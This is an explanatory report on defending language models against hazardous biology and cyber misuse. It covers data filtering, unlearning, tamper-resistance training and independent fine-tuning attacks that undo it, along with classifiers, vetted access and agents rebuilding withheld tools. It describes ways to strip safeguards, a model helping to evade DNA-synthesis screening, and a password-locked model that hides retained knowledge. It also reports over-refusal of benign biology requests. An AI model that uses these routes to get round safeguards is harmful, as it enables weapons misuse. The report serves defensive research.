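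Filtering can also make a model harder to control. A company will usually want its model to decline questions on the filtered subject, because invented answers about medicine or chemistry can be dangerous too. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. When whole documents had been filtered out, the model refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. The model trained with only individual tokens removed avoided this problem and learned the distinction better than an unfiltered model did. This is another reason to fund finer filters before broader ones.

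### What happens at larger scale

Filtering has to work on models far larger than any in these experiments. O'Brien has said that EleutherAI and another group, Geodesic Research, wanted to work out scaling laws for filtering, which would predict its effect from a model's size, but lacked the computing power. Since then, Rathi and Radford have measured filtering's effect in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, Maiwald and colleagues up to 3 billion, and Roland and colleagues up to 5 billion. All three studies found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens as models grow.

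This is encouraging, but it mostly describes how well models predict text or sequences. The gap can widen even while the filtered model improves, because the unfiltered model improves faster, as happened with the protein models. An attacker cares about what the filtered model can do, and a large filtered model may well perform better on the filtered material than a small unfiltered one.

Missed documents may also matter more with larger models and training sets. Shilov and colleagues cite research on deliberately planted training data, in which the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same holds for facts, a filter that misses one in fifty of the documents it should remove becomes less adequate as the training set grows, because more of them get through. Rathi and Radford are more optimistic. They found that a poor classifier can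 still make an effective filter if the developer sets it to remove more and uses more pretraining compute to compensate.

The evidence conflicts on how model size affects recovery. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their pretraining, to regain medical knowledge, but Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed a greater share. This may be because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining data, so the total they measured the attack against grew quickly, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. In absolute terms, larger protein models cost more to restore, though the sums were still tiny.

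A funder can't extrapolate from these results to a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. The most useful next experiment would train text models of several sizes with and without a careful filter, replace what the filter removes with harmless biology, and then attack every model until the targeted knowledge came back. It should include practical tasks as well as exam questions, and newer unlearning methods such as UNDO alongside RMU. This would cost far more than a typical unlearning paper, because each model needs a full pretraining run. It would also show how much protection the next dollar spent on filtering would buy, an estimate that the argument for moving money out of unlearning has so far lacked.

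## The case for making models resist tampering

A developer who can't stop people from fine-tuning a model could try to make their fine-tuning fail. The usual approach is to simulate the attack during training and adjust the weights until the simulated attacker makes little progress. Like unlearning, this works on an existing model without repeating pretraining.

The goal differs from removal. Removal should leave nothing in the weights to recover. A tamper-resistant model may still contain the knowledge, provided that bringing it back takes long enough. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give a definition of recovery time that makes this precise. If an attacker runs attack $A$ on a model released with weights $\theta$, and $\theta_t$ are the weights after $t$ updates, then

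$$\tau(\theta; A) = \min\{t : L(\theta_t) \le \epsilon\}.$$

Here $L$ is the expected prediction loss on the attacker's data and $\epsilon$ is the level at which the attack counts as a success. The developer should care about the smallest $\tau$ among the attacks people could realistically try, since an attacker needs only one that works.

Removing knowledge doesn't guarantee a long recovery time. Rosati and colleagues give an example in which the input $X$ is either 1 or −1, the right answer is always $X$, and the model outputs $aX$. If the developer releases the model with $a = 0$, the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. But a single update can move $a$ to 1, which makes every answer right. They also construct a case in which the weights fully retain a piece of information, but the recovery time still varies depending on when it appeared in training.

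Their test on the Deep Ignorance models is more contentious. In a short fine-tuning attack, the filtered model relearned more slowly than the unfiltered one. Rosati and colleagues then changed the filtered model's weights in a way that took little compute and left its outputs the same. After this change, it caught up on the questions used for fine-tuning, scoring 69.3% against the unfiltered model's 68.9%. A similar change to the unfiltered model made it relearn more slowly than the original filtered one. They conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the attack had only 293 updates, compared with 10,000 in the original study, and the filtered model still trailed on held-out questions, with 54% against 60%. But the result shows that recovery speed depends on more than the knowledge stored in a model.

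### Training against a simulated attacker

The best-known method is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced. TAR solves one training problem inside another. The inner loop plays the attacker and fine-tunes the model, and the outer loop changes the starting weights so that the attacker does badly:

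$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim \mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\left[L_{\mathrm{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta); D_{\mathrm{TR}})\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta; D_{\text{retain}}).$$

$\theta$ is the weights the developer will release. $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$ is a set of simulated attacks, and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the weights that one of them produces. $D_{\mathrm{TR}}$ is hazardous text, and the tamper-resistance loss $L_{\mathrm{TR}}$ is low when the attacked model still handles that text badly. $D_{\text{retain}}$ is ordinary text, and the retain loss $L_{\text{retain}}$ rises when the model predicts it less well or when the model's activations drift from what they were before this training. The two $\lambda$s weight the two losses.

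In practice, the procedure for hazardous knowledge runs as follows.

1. The developer applies an ordinary unlearning method, which needn't resist tampering.
2. An algorithm copies the model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
3. It measures $L_{\mathrm{TR}}$ on the attacked copy and works out which change to the copy's weights would lower it.
4. It makes that change to the original weights instead, together with an update for the retain loss, and discards the copy.
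5. The algorithm repeats steps 2 to 4, for 750 rounds in all.

Step 4 is approximate. An exact version would require the developer to calculate how each change to the starting weights alters the whole course of the attack, which may be infeasible for a large model. TAR instead treats the attack as adding a fixed shift to the weights, so a change that helps at the end of the attack should also help at the start.

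The choice of $L_{\mathrm{TR}}$ also matters. Tamirisa and colleagues had more success rewarding the attacked model for uncertainty than with the more obvious approach of maximizing the attacker's prediction loss. An uncertain model spreads its predictions across many possible next tokens. When they maximized the loss instead, it rose sharply early in the simulated attack and the attacker soon recovered.

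They used TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and attacked the resulting model with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most lasting 500 steps. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the scores after attack are averages over all the attacks. General accuracy is measured on the MMLU subjects unrelated to the one unlearned.

| WMDP subject | Original model | RMU, before → after attack | TAR, before → after attack | General accuracy, original → TAR |
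|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2 → 64.9 | 28.1 → 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 → 46.0 | 28.4 → 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 → 42.2 | 23.6 → 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

In 2024, no other method came close to TAR's result, but TAR lowered general accuracy by about 11 points. It also protected refusal training much less. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

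These averages overstate the method's robustness, because an attacker can discard failed attempts and keep the one that works. Tamirisa and colleagues themselves reported that TAR held up unevenly against some learning rates and against fine-tuning methods that train only a small set of added weights.

### Working on the activations

Several other methods are meant to disrupt, without simulating fine-tuning, how the network internally processes harmful material, so that the disruption is hard to reverse.

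In 2024, Domenic Rosati and others proposed representation noising, which trains a model so that its activations on harmful questions look like random noise at every layer. They originally claimed that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples of harmful answers.

Circuit breaking also changes the activations on harmful text, but it moves them away from their old values instead of towards noise. The developer trains small sets of added weights at several layers until the new activations are orthogonal to the originals, so they have no component in the old direction. The training also requires activations on harmless text to stay the same.

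Latent adversarial training also uses a simulated attacker, but this one disturbs the model's activations instead of its weights. The attacker searches for a disturbance that produces the unwanted behaviour, and training teaches the model to behave well despite it. O'Brien and colleagues consider circuit breaking combined with this training to be closely related to TAR. They used the combination in their experiments instead of TAR because TAR takes a lot of compute and is delicate.

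SEAM, a method from 2025, tries to make harmful fine-tuning wreck the model. It adds the loss

$$L_{\mathrm{SD}} = \cos\left(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{harmful}},\; \nabla_\theta L_{\text{benign}}\right),$$

where each gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ shows how the prediction loss on one kind of text responds to changes in the weights. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Training pushes it towards −1, so that every step that improves the model on harmful text should make it worse at everything else.

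### What happened when others attacked

All of these methods have done poorly in independent tests. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) reports new attacks on the models released with TAR and representation noising.

Qi and colleagues began by rerunning attacks that the defenses' inventors had already tried. The published code had no randomness, so they introduced some and ran each attack five times. For representation noising, the most successful run left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one in two of the three main settings. For TAR, they reran three attacks on the biology model. In the original test, two had failed completely and the third had raised the score to about 45%. In the reruns, each attack's best run raised it above 60%. Small changes to the learning rate or the fine-tuning method were also enough to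 undo the protection, often more reliably.

The problem extends beyond one method to how tamper resistance is tested. An early version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* claimed that its method, TAR, resisted up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps and 28 adversaries. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of the 28 used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. Testing many variations of one attack reveals little about resistance to other attacks. Independent evaluations can also overstate resistance. TAR had seemed to withstand Che and colleagues' attacks, so a reader of their study alone would have thought that the protection was solid and that the loss of fluency was its main fault.

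Training on harmless text also undid both safeguards, so neither had removed the harmful knowledge. A hundred harmless examples largely restored the representation-noising model's tendency to answer harmful questions, and text from the retain set restored most of the TAR model's biology score.

Qi and colleagues suggest that developers should make claims more like those for burglar-resistant safes. A safe with one common rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful to buyers even though nobody takes it to mean that the safe is unbreakable.

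Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) later extended these results to newer methods in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, bypassing both TAR and SEAM without any fine-tuning. The safeguards they tested mostly taught the model to refuse and left the harmful knowledge in it, so it's not surprising that they found another way to reach it.

In *TamperBench*, the broadest re-test, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 models to nine kinds of tampering. For each pairing of model and attack, they searched automatically for the most damaging settings, but counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general exam by no more than a tenth. They graded answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and persuasiveness. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

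Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, including circuit breaking, latent adversarial training and TAR. Only TAR clearly lowered the worst score, by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88, but its accuracy on the general exam was about 18% before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, to three models, and none withstood all the attacks. They studied only refusal, so these results don't rule out a method that durably keeps knowledge out of a model. Ordinary models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as small ones.

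For training applied after pretraining, the best independently tested result is resistance to several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, although the methods' inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats the estimate and describes training data curation as a state-of-the-art way to keep models benign under modification. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) still described the goal as making a safeguard about as costly to remove as it would be to retrain the model, which is far beyond several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

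### Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model

Circuit breaking looks most useful as a supplement to filtering, which does nothing about knowledge that a user supplies.

O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models answered well when they could read the abstract. Models with circuit breaking were less able to answer correctly even with the abstract, because the method disrupts how the network processes the whole subject, including text in the prompt.

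Adding circuit breaking also strengthened the filtered models where they had been weak, making them robust to prompts containing example questions and answers and more resistant to an attacker who altered their activations. It may have helped slightly against fine-tuning. Latent adversarial training made little difference overall, though it helped against some prompt attacks.

Every defence failed against an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then gave it the relevant text. This is roughly what one would expect, because fine-tuning weakens circuit breaking and the text supplies the information that the filter removed.

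How much that matters depends on how useful a model is when all it knows about the subject is what someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a model may offer limited uplift, because a person who can find the right papers could read them directly. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search for and use such material better than novices do, and that the same may be true of models, though they know of no direct test in large models. If it is true of models, a filtered model would remain a poor assistant even with a search engine, and circuit breaking would add to the protection that filtering already provides.

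### Is tamper resistance attainable?

Fabien Roger thinks good resistance to fine-tuning is hopeless against an attacker with full access to the weights and decent resources. Roger expects attackers to have a much bigger advantage here than with jailbreaks. Finding a new jailbreak can be tedious, but a little effort varying a fine-tuning attack helps the attacker enormously, and developers struggle to patch each variation. TAR could probably be adapted to resist the fine-tuning method that broke it, since it trains against whatever attacks the developer includes. But Roger is concerned that resistance to one method didn't carry over to another that is commonly used.

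The record supports this. Tang and Khanna's hardened models, which were also trained against a simulated attacker, failed when the attack changed or grew. But the record covers only a few years of work, and Casper and colleagues list approaches that nobody has properly tried. Existing methods train against a narrow class of attacks, so training against a wider mix might generalise better. Running the training for much longer, or during pretraining, might also make the resistance harder to remove. Researchers could study models that lack knowledge of a subject, such as those trained on filtered data, and design training that imitates them. Casper and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be fundamental limits to what training after pretraining can do.

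Supporters reply more modestly that a safeguard can be worth having even if it eventually fails. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, and say that developers can only hope to make undoing it burdensome enough. They doubt that anyone has managed even this, because thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

An essay on the EA Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, treats safeguards as a way to gain time for other defences. Once breaking a safeguard costs as much as training an equivalent model from scratch, making it harder to break adds no protection, because an attacker would train a new model instead. This limit falls every year as chips and algorithms improve. According to the essay, the central question is how the cost of breaking a safeguard grows with the size of the model.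 If it grows faster than the model does, developers could protect the large models that matter most. It may well grow more slowly, because larger models need fewer examples to learn something and can better infer missing knowledge from related material. Maiwald and colleagues have since measured this relationship for filtered protein models. The re-tests of TAR and representation noising described above used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the trend.

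If the aim is to delay attackers, researchers also need to measure the delay. Most tests record a model's behavior only before and after an attack, so a safeguard that slowed the attacker can look the same as one that did nothing. *TamperTest*, a recent testing framework, tracks the model's behavior throughout the attack and combines the results into a single score.

Some evidence suggests that tamper resistance can help against weak attacks. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to a short run with very little harmful data and tuned a defence called Booster against it, one model's score for harmful answers after the attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. The same defence failed against the full attack. The weak attack resembles a customer slipping a few bad examples past a company's fine-tuning service, or a business fine-tuning carelessly on its own data. Tamper resistance may therefore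 be more useful at present to developers who control the fine-tuning than to open-weight developers, for whom researchers mostly designed it.

Funding more work on tamper resistance has a possible downside. Roger has pointed out that success could be dangerous because it could undermine the retraining test that Deeb and Roger use to check whether knowledge has been removed. The test works only because fine-tuning is so good at reviving stored knowledge, so a model that blocked the revival could pass without having lost any of that knowledge.

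Roger imagines a model that seems to have forgotten something hazardous but recalls it whenever a prompt contains a secret password. Outsiders without the password couldn't extract the knowledge even with full access to the weights, so the retraining test would wrongly indicate that it was gone. Failed extraction would be no more reassuring if a developer used the same technique without a password. So far, researchers can trust the test because tamper resistance is weak. Funders of stronger tamper resistance should also fund a way to detect stored knowledge without fine-tuning.

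## The case for restricting access to models

A developer who keeps a model's weights private and controls any fine-tuning service can deny attackers the access that a relearning attack needs. Supporters of access restriction argue that no change to the weights has reliably survived an attacker who has them. They conclude that developers should govern hazardous capabilities by deciding who can use, fine-tune or download a model.

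The premise fits the record of unlearning and tamper resistance, and even filtering the training data mostly makes the attacker work longer. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), attackers can often remove an open-weight model's safety classifiers too, though the effort varies. A classifier is a separate program, so someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave it out.

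Restricting access also lets a developer leave virology knowledge in the model and offer it only to some people, whereas unlearning removes it for everyone, including vaccine researchers.

### How the controls work

Refusal training changes the model itself, while classifiers work outside it. An input classifier checks the user's request, an output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it, and either can stop the exchange. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used classifiers to send requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told users when this happened. The company deliberately made the classifiers overcautious, and they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

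Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on almost any request, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks that preventing such jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and wants them to take enough time and resources that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. This kind of defence takes a lot of compute. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks before releasing GPT-5.6.

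Account monitoring looks for patterns that no single request would reveal. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Monitoring can lead to a ban, but the user keeps any answers they have already received.

With vetted access, a developer loosens the safeguards for people it has checked. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it first to a small group of network defenders and infrastructure companies. OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers and government and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

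According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company trained this model for biologists not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and doesn't block its answers in real time. OpenAI relies mainly on choosing who can use the model. It checks each applicant's research purpose, oversight and security, monitors use afterwards, and can narrow or revoke access. The model should still refuse malicious requests that would help someone build a biological weapon, but if someone steals an approved scientist's login, those refusals and the monitoring are the only safeguards left.

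A company that sells fine-tuning can check the customer's training text and test the finished model before serving it. The test probably matters more, because harmless text was often enough to restore knowledge in the relearning experiments, and a screen only for dangerous text would have let that text through.

In a staged release, a few users get the model before everyone else. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026 and released a model of that class to the public in June, once it judged its classifiers strong enough. Axios reports that in Anthropic's recent testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. If attackers had a model that fast, defenders would have very little time to install a fix, so a two-month head start is worth having.

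All of these controls depend on withholding the weights. A developer who publishes them can't call them back.

### A failed layer in GPT-6.2 Astra

Developers usually combine several controls so that one can catch what another misses. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a case in which one of these controls had almost disappeared. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, examined versions of OpenAI's model that shared a checkpoint but had different safeguards.

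SecureBio asked GPT-6.2 Astra, working as an agent, to get around the screening that DNA synthesis companies use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. With the biological classifiers switched off, earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request before release. An early version of Astra refused 2.1%. It sometimes swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and kept helping, which is only partly reassuring because the same help might work with the dangerous sequence.

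SecureBio received the model on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied a corrected version, which refused every request even without classifiers. In the versions with full production safeguards, the classifiers had blocked every request throughout.

An outsider testing only the finished product would therefore have seen a perfect score and missed the problem. Suppose a classifier lets through one such request in a hundred. If the model refuses everything that reaches it, no request succeeds. If the model refuses 2.1%, then 0.98% of all such requests still succeed, compared with 1% if it had no refusal training. SecureBio notes that users might jailbreak the classifiers and that developers may switch them off for trusted customers. Either would leave the model's own behaviour as the last barrier, and the second requires no attack on the classifiers.

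The corrected version's 100% score comes from one benchmark and doesn't show how well its refusals withstand jailbreaks. Still, with four days of work, independent testers found a fault in a leading model before its release. Companies already have commercial reasons to pay for classifiers, so outside funders may do more good by paying for tests like this one, especially tests of each layer with the others switched off.

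### What legitimate users lose

Classifiers often can't tell a vaccine researcher from someone pretending to be one. SecureBio measures how often models refuse legitimate requests with BioTIER, a set of 542 biology prompts that experts sorted by risk. According to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the hazardous prompts, but on October 29 it answered only 37.3% of the benign and borderline ones. A week later it answered 56.7%, and its refusal rate on hazardous prompts had hardly changed. This suggests that the earlier setting was stricter than necessary, at least on this test.

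Grok 4.7 showed the opposite trade-off. It answered nearly all the benign prompts but refused only about 80% of the hazardous ones, down from 88.5% a month earlier. SecureBio traced the changes in both models' responses to blocks outside the models themselves. This supports Anthropic's argument that it can update classifiers quickly, but it also means a company can weaken a safeguard overnight without users noticing.

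Anthropic has narrowed its biology restrictions since June. IntuitionLabs says about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model after an August update. But The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that Fable 5 still sent virology, toxicology and molecular design requests to the weaker model, so it was not yet usable for professional research or drug development.

Vetting can give users back capabilities that classifiers block, but applying is a burden. GPT-Rosalind's customers must have strong identity checks, controls against insider threats and enterprise-grade security, which a drug company already has but a small university lab may not. To widen access, OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide in September (*Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, 2026) and offered eligible academic labs sponsored access in October (*Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research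 labs*). Labs that don't qualify, or whose countries' institutions OpenAI finds hard to check, still can't use it.

The arrangement also gives a few companies, and the governments they answer to, a lot of power over who can do advanced science. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company had wanted a broad release but began with a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, and told the government who was taking part. That may have been a sensible precaution, but the same controls would let a company shut out a critic or a competitor, and a rejected applicant may have nowhere to appeal.

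Restricting access also hinders safety research. Nearly all the relearning experiments used open-weight models, because outsiders can't fine-tune or inspect a model they can't access. If every developer withheld its weights and offered no research access, the public would have to rely on developers' claims about whether unlearning works.

### Open-weight models catch up

The biggest practical objection is that restrictions bind only the companies that adopt them. The best open-weight models trail the best closed models by months, and researchers say that China's embrace of open weights is closing the gap between China and the United States, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. People also publish copies of open-weight models that have already been trained not to refuse requests, so users can get one without knowing how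 to fine-tune a model.

A hazardous capability that a company restricts today may thus be available without restriction fairly soon. Distillation could make this happen sooner, since a rival could use it to copy a leading model and release the copy without safeguards. Anthropic's classifiers also screen for attempts to distill Fable 5.

Supporters can reply that a delay of some months is still useful. Software companies can fix flaws in that time, and DNA suppliers can improve their screening. But the delay helps only if defenders use it, so it would be a stretch to call this governing the capability. The delay is most useful when the closed model is far more dangerous than the best open one, and it helps very little once an open model can do the same thing.

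Closed models also get misused. CBS News mentions a September 2026 revelation that someone had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons work. But the developer of a closed model can at least look for such use and cut it off, whereas nobody monitors a copy on a private computer.

### Rebuilding a withheld tool

Withholding a model may not help if an AI agent can build another. GovAI has warned that coding agents could help people get around safeguards by modifying biological AI tools or making new ones. Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, tested this directly. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio, asked four agents to reproduce selected functions of three published tools:

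- ProteinMPNN designs a chain of amino acids to fit a given protein shape.
- RFdiffusion3 generates new protein structures, though the test covered only its simplest use.
- The third tool designs drug-like molecules. Its developers described it in a paper but kept the code and the model private, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues don't name it.

Each agent had 12 hours, one graphics chip and no internet access. It received training data and either the abstract or the full text of the tool's paper. The table shows the average score from three attempts with the full text, as a percentage of the original tool's score.

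| Agent | Private molecule tool | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7 | 109.5 | 22.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5 | 90.5 | 99.6 (copied known structures) |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 99.2 | 92.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 99.9 | 76.7 | 18.2 |

An attempt cost $13 to $31 on average, depending on the tool. Kimi K3 did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on the first two tools, so keeping the strongest agents closed wouldn't have prevented this. The researchers also wanted to test Claude Fable 5, but it refused.

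Withholding details helped surprisingly little. With only the abstract, all four agents still matched the private tool's score. On ProteinMPNN, the agents averaged 84.5% with the abstract and 92.2% with the paper. The original developers' code reached 89% when run for the same 12 hours, so by this measure having the paper was about as useful as having the code.

These scores exaggerate how completely the agents rebuilt the tools. For the private tool, the score is the share of generated molecules that are chemically valid. That standard is easy to meet and doesn't show that any of the molecules would be useful. ProteinMPNN has been public since 2022, and an automated check found signs in 17 of 24 attempts that the agents may have remembered details of it.

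No agent clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3, the most complex tool. GPT-5.6 Sol got its high score by returning known protein structures from a lookup table. Claude Opus 5 reached about 60% in its two best attempts, but almost none of its proteins contained the flat strands called beta sheets, while 98 of the real tool's 100 proteins did. The original training code scored zero in the same 12 hours, so perhaps no one could have succeeded with so little computing. SecureBio has since reported scores of 77.9% to 106.6% across the ReproBAIT tasks for a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards, though a high score on RFdiffusion3 means little until someone rules out copying.

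So far, agents threaten the secrecy of simple tools more than that of complex ones. The researchers also helped the agents by giving them the training data, which a real attacker might not have.

### Restricting the data

If an attacker can't easily replace data, governments could restrict the data instead of the model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. The lowest, BDL-0, covers the vast majority of data and carries no restrictions. BDL-1 includes the genetic sequences of viruses that infect animals and plants. The highest, BDL-4, covers data linking changes in potential pandemic viruses to greater spread, severity or ability to evade immunity. The rules would apply only to newly created data, and officials would lift them for a pathogen causing a major outbreak.

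For the most sensitive levels of data, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results could leave. If they trained a model on highly hazardous data there, they couldn't remove the weights. Health researchers in England and the United States already use such systems for patient records, but nobody has shown that these systems can handle large AI training runs.

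Data controls could also make the protection from pretraining filtering last longer, because an attacker can easily undo the filtering only with a suitable dataset. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that controlling the data needed for harmful fine-tuning would reduce concerns about releasing models openly.

However, the proposal comes too late for data already public, including the kind of viral sequences that Maiwald and colleagues used to restore their protein models. Bloomfield and colleagues also assume that dangerous abilities require both a virus's sequence and laboratory data on what the virus does. They acknowledge that some models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will thrive, and that they would have to revise the scheme if models can generalise that far. Like filtering, the approach seems better suited to biology than to hacking.

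## Does quick recovery show that the knowledge was never removed?

Keeping dangerous data from attackers protects an unlearned model only if they need that data to restore the dangerous knowledge. If the knowledge is still in the weights, fine-tuning on a few harmless texts may be enough to recover it. The result of a relearning attack often leaves unclear whether unlearning removed the knowledge. Suppose someone fine-tunes an unlearned model on biology papers, and its score on hazardous biology rises from 27% to 60%. The knowledge may still have been in the weights, and fine-tuning only removed whatever was blocking it. Or the model may have lost the knowledge and learned it again from the papers.

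Whether the knowledge was still in the model affects what a funder should prioritize. If it was, unlearning gave about as much protection as refusal training, and filtering the training data has a real advantage. Research on more thorough removal would also be worth funding. But if the model learned everything from the attacker's papers, the same attack should work about as well on a filtered model. Moving money from unlearning to filtering would then gain little, and controls on models and data would look better. The attack would also be less worrying, since the attacker must already have had the information.

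Quick recovery alone doesn't show that the knowledge was never removed. Rosati and colleagues constructed a one-weight example in which the model holds nothing about the answer and still learns it in a single update. Deeb and Roger similarly object to counting fine-tuning steps, because without a reliable baseline nobody can tell whether recovery in 50 steps means that the knowledge was hidden or that it was gone. Researchers can address this problem by testing the model on facts that the attack didn't supply, or by running the same attack on a model that never had the knowledge.

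### Testing on facts the attacker didn't supply

Deeb and Roger's retraining test takes the first approach. It needs independent facts, so that someone who knows some of them can't work out the rest. Suppose a model has learned the opening years of 100 invented lighthouses, and picks the right year from four options for 95 of the lighthouses. The test then has four steps.

1. The developer unlearns all 100 dates, and the model's score drops to about 25, which is what guessing would give.
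2. An evaluator playing the attacker splits the dates at random into a group of 80, called $T$, and a group of 20, called $V$.
3. The evaluator fine-tunes the unlearned model on $T$ and never shows it $V$.
4. The evaluator asks the model about $V$.

The model will do well on the 80 dates in $T$ whatever unlearning did, because it has just been trained on them. Its answers on the other 20, in $V$, are more informative. Marrow Point's opening in 1887 gives no clue about when Cape Tolly opened, so if the model now gets 18 of the 20 right, those dates must still have been in its weights after unlearning. If it gets about five right, it is probably guessing. The test would not work if one company had opened all the lighthouses in the same year, because the dates in $T$ would then reveal those in $V$.

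Fine-tuning on $T$ can help with $V$ because the developer unlearned both groups together. Whatever stops the model from giving the dates in $T$ probably also stops it from giving those in $V$, and training it to answer about one group tends to free the other. Deeb and Roger write the developer's task as

$$U^* = \arg\min_{U}\,\max_{\text{Attack}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(V,T)}\left[\text{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{Attack}_T(U_{T\cup V}(\theta))\big)\right].$$

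Here $\theta$ is the original model's weights, $U_{T\cup V}$ is unlearning applied to both groups, and $\text{Attack}_T$ is any attack that uses only $T$. The average is over random splits of the facts. The developer wants the unlearning method that minimizes the best such attack's accuracy on $V$. Fine-tuning on $T$ is only one such attack, so a better one might recover more.

They ran the test on Llama 3 8B with three sets of facts that the model had learned in pretraining. One set had the years of twentieth-century events, such as the release of Pac-Man in 1980. Another came from MMLU, with the questions grouped into subjects that share little information. The last had the 785 biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP that remained after they aggressively removed near-duplicates and questions that test a skill. In each case, they retrained on 628 facts and tested on 157. They unlearned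 from ordinary sentences but tested with multiple-choice questions, so a method couldn't do well merely by making the model bad at answering in the test's format.

The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and a simple form of false teaching, in which the model trains on statements of the wrong options. For the main results, Deeb and Roger chose unlearning strengths that cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep. They measured

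$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}.$$

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets, so most of the knowledge came back. That figure slightly overstates the recovery, because a model that guesses still gets a quarter of the questions right. If the original model scored 80%, a model that had lost all the knowledge would still have a recovery rate of 31%, and a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%, or 83% of the original's margin over guessing.

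The need to protect the model's other abilities does not seem to explain why the methods failed. When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, retraining still restored the model's knowledge of the dates of historical events.

They also checked that the test detects knowledge known to be present. They fine-tuned a model on random birthdays, changing only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they unlearned some of the birthdays, changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, even though the layers that had learned them were unchanged. Retraining brought it back to 83%. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same kind of retraining. So a high score on $V$ is good evidence that the weights still held the facts.

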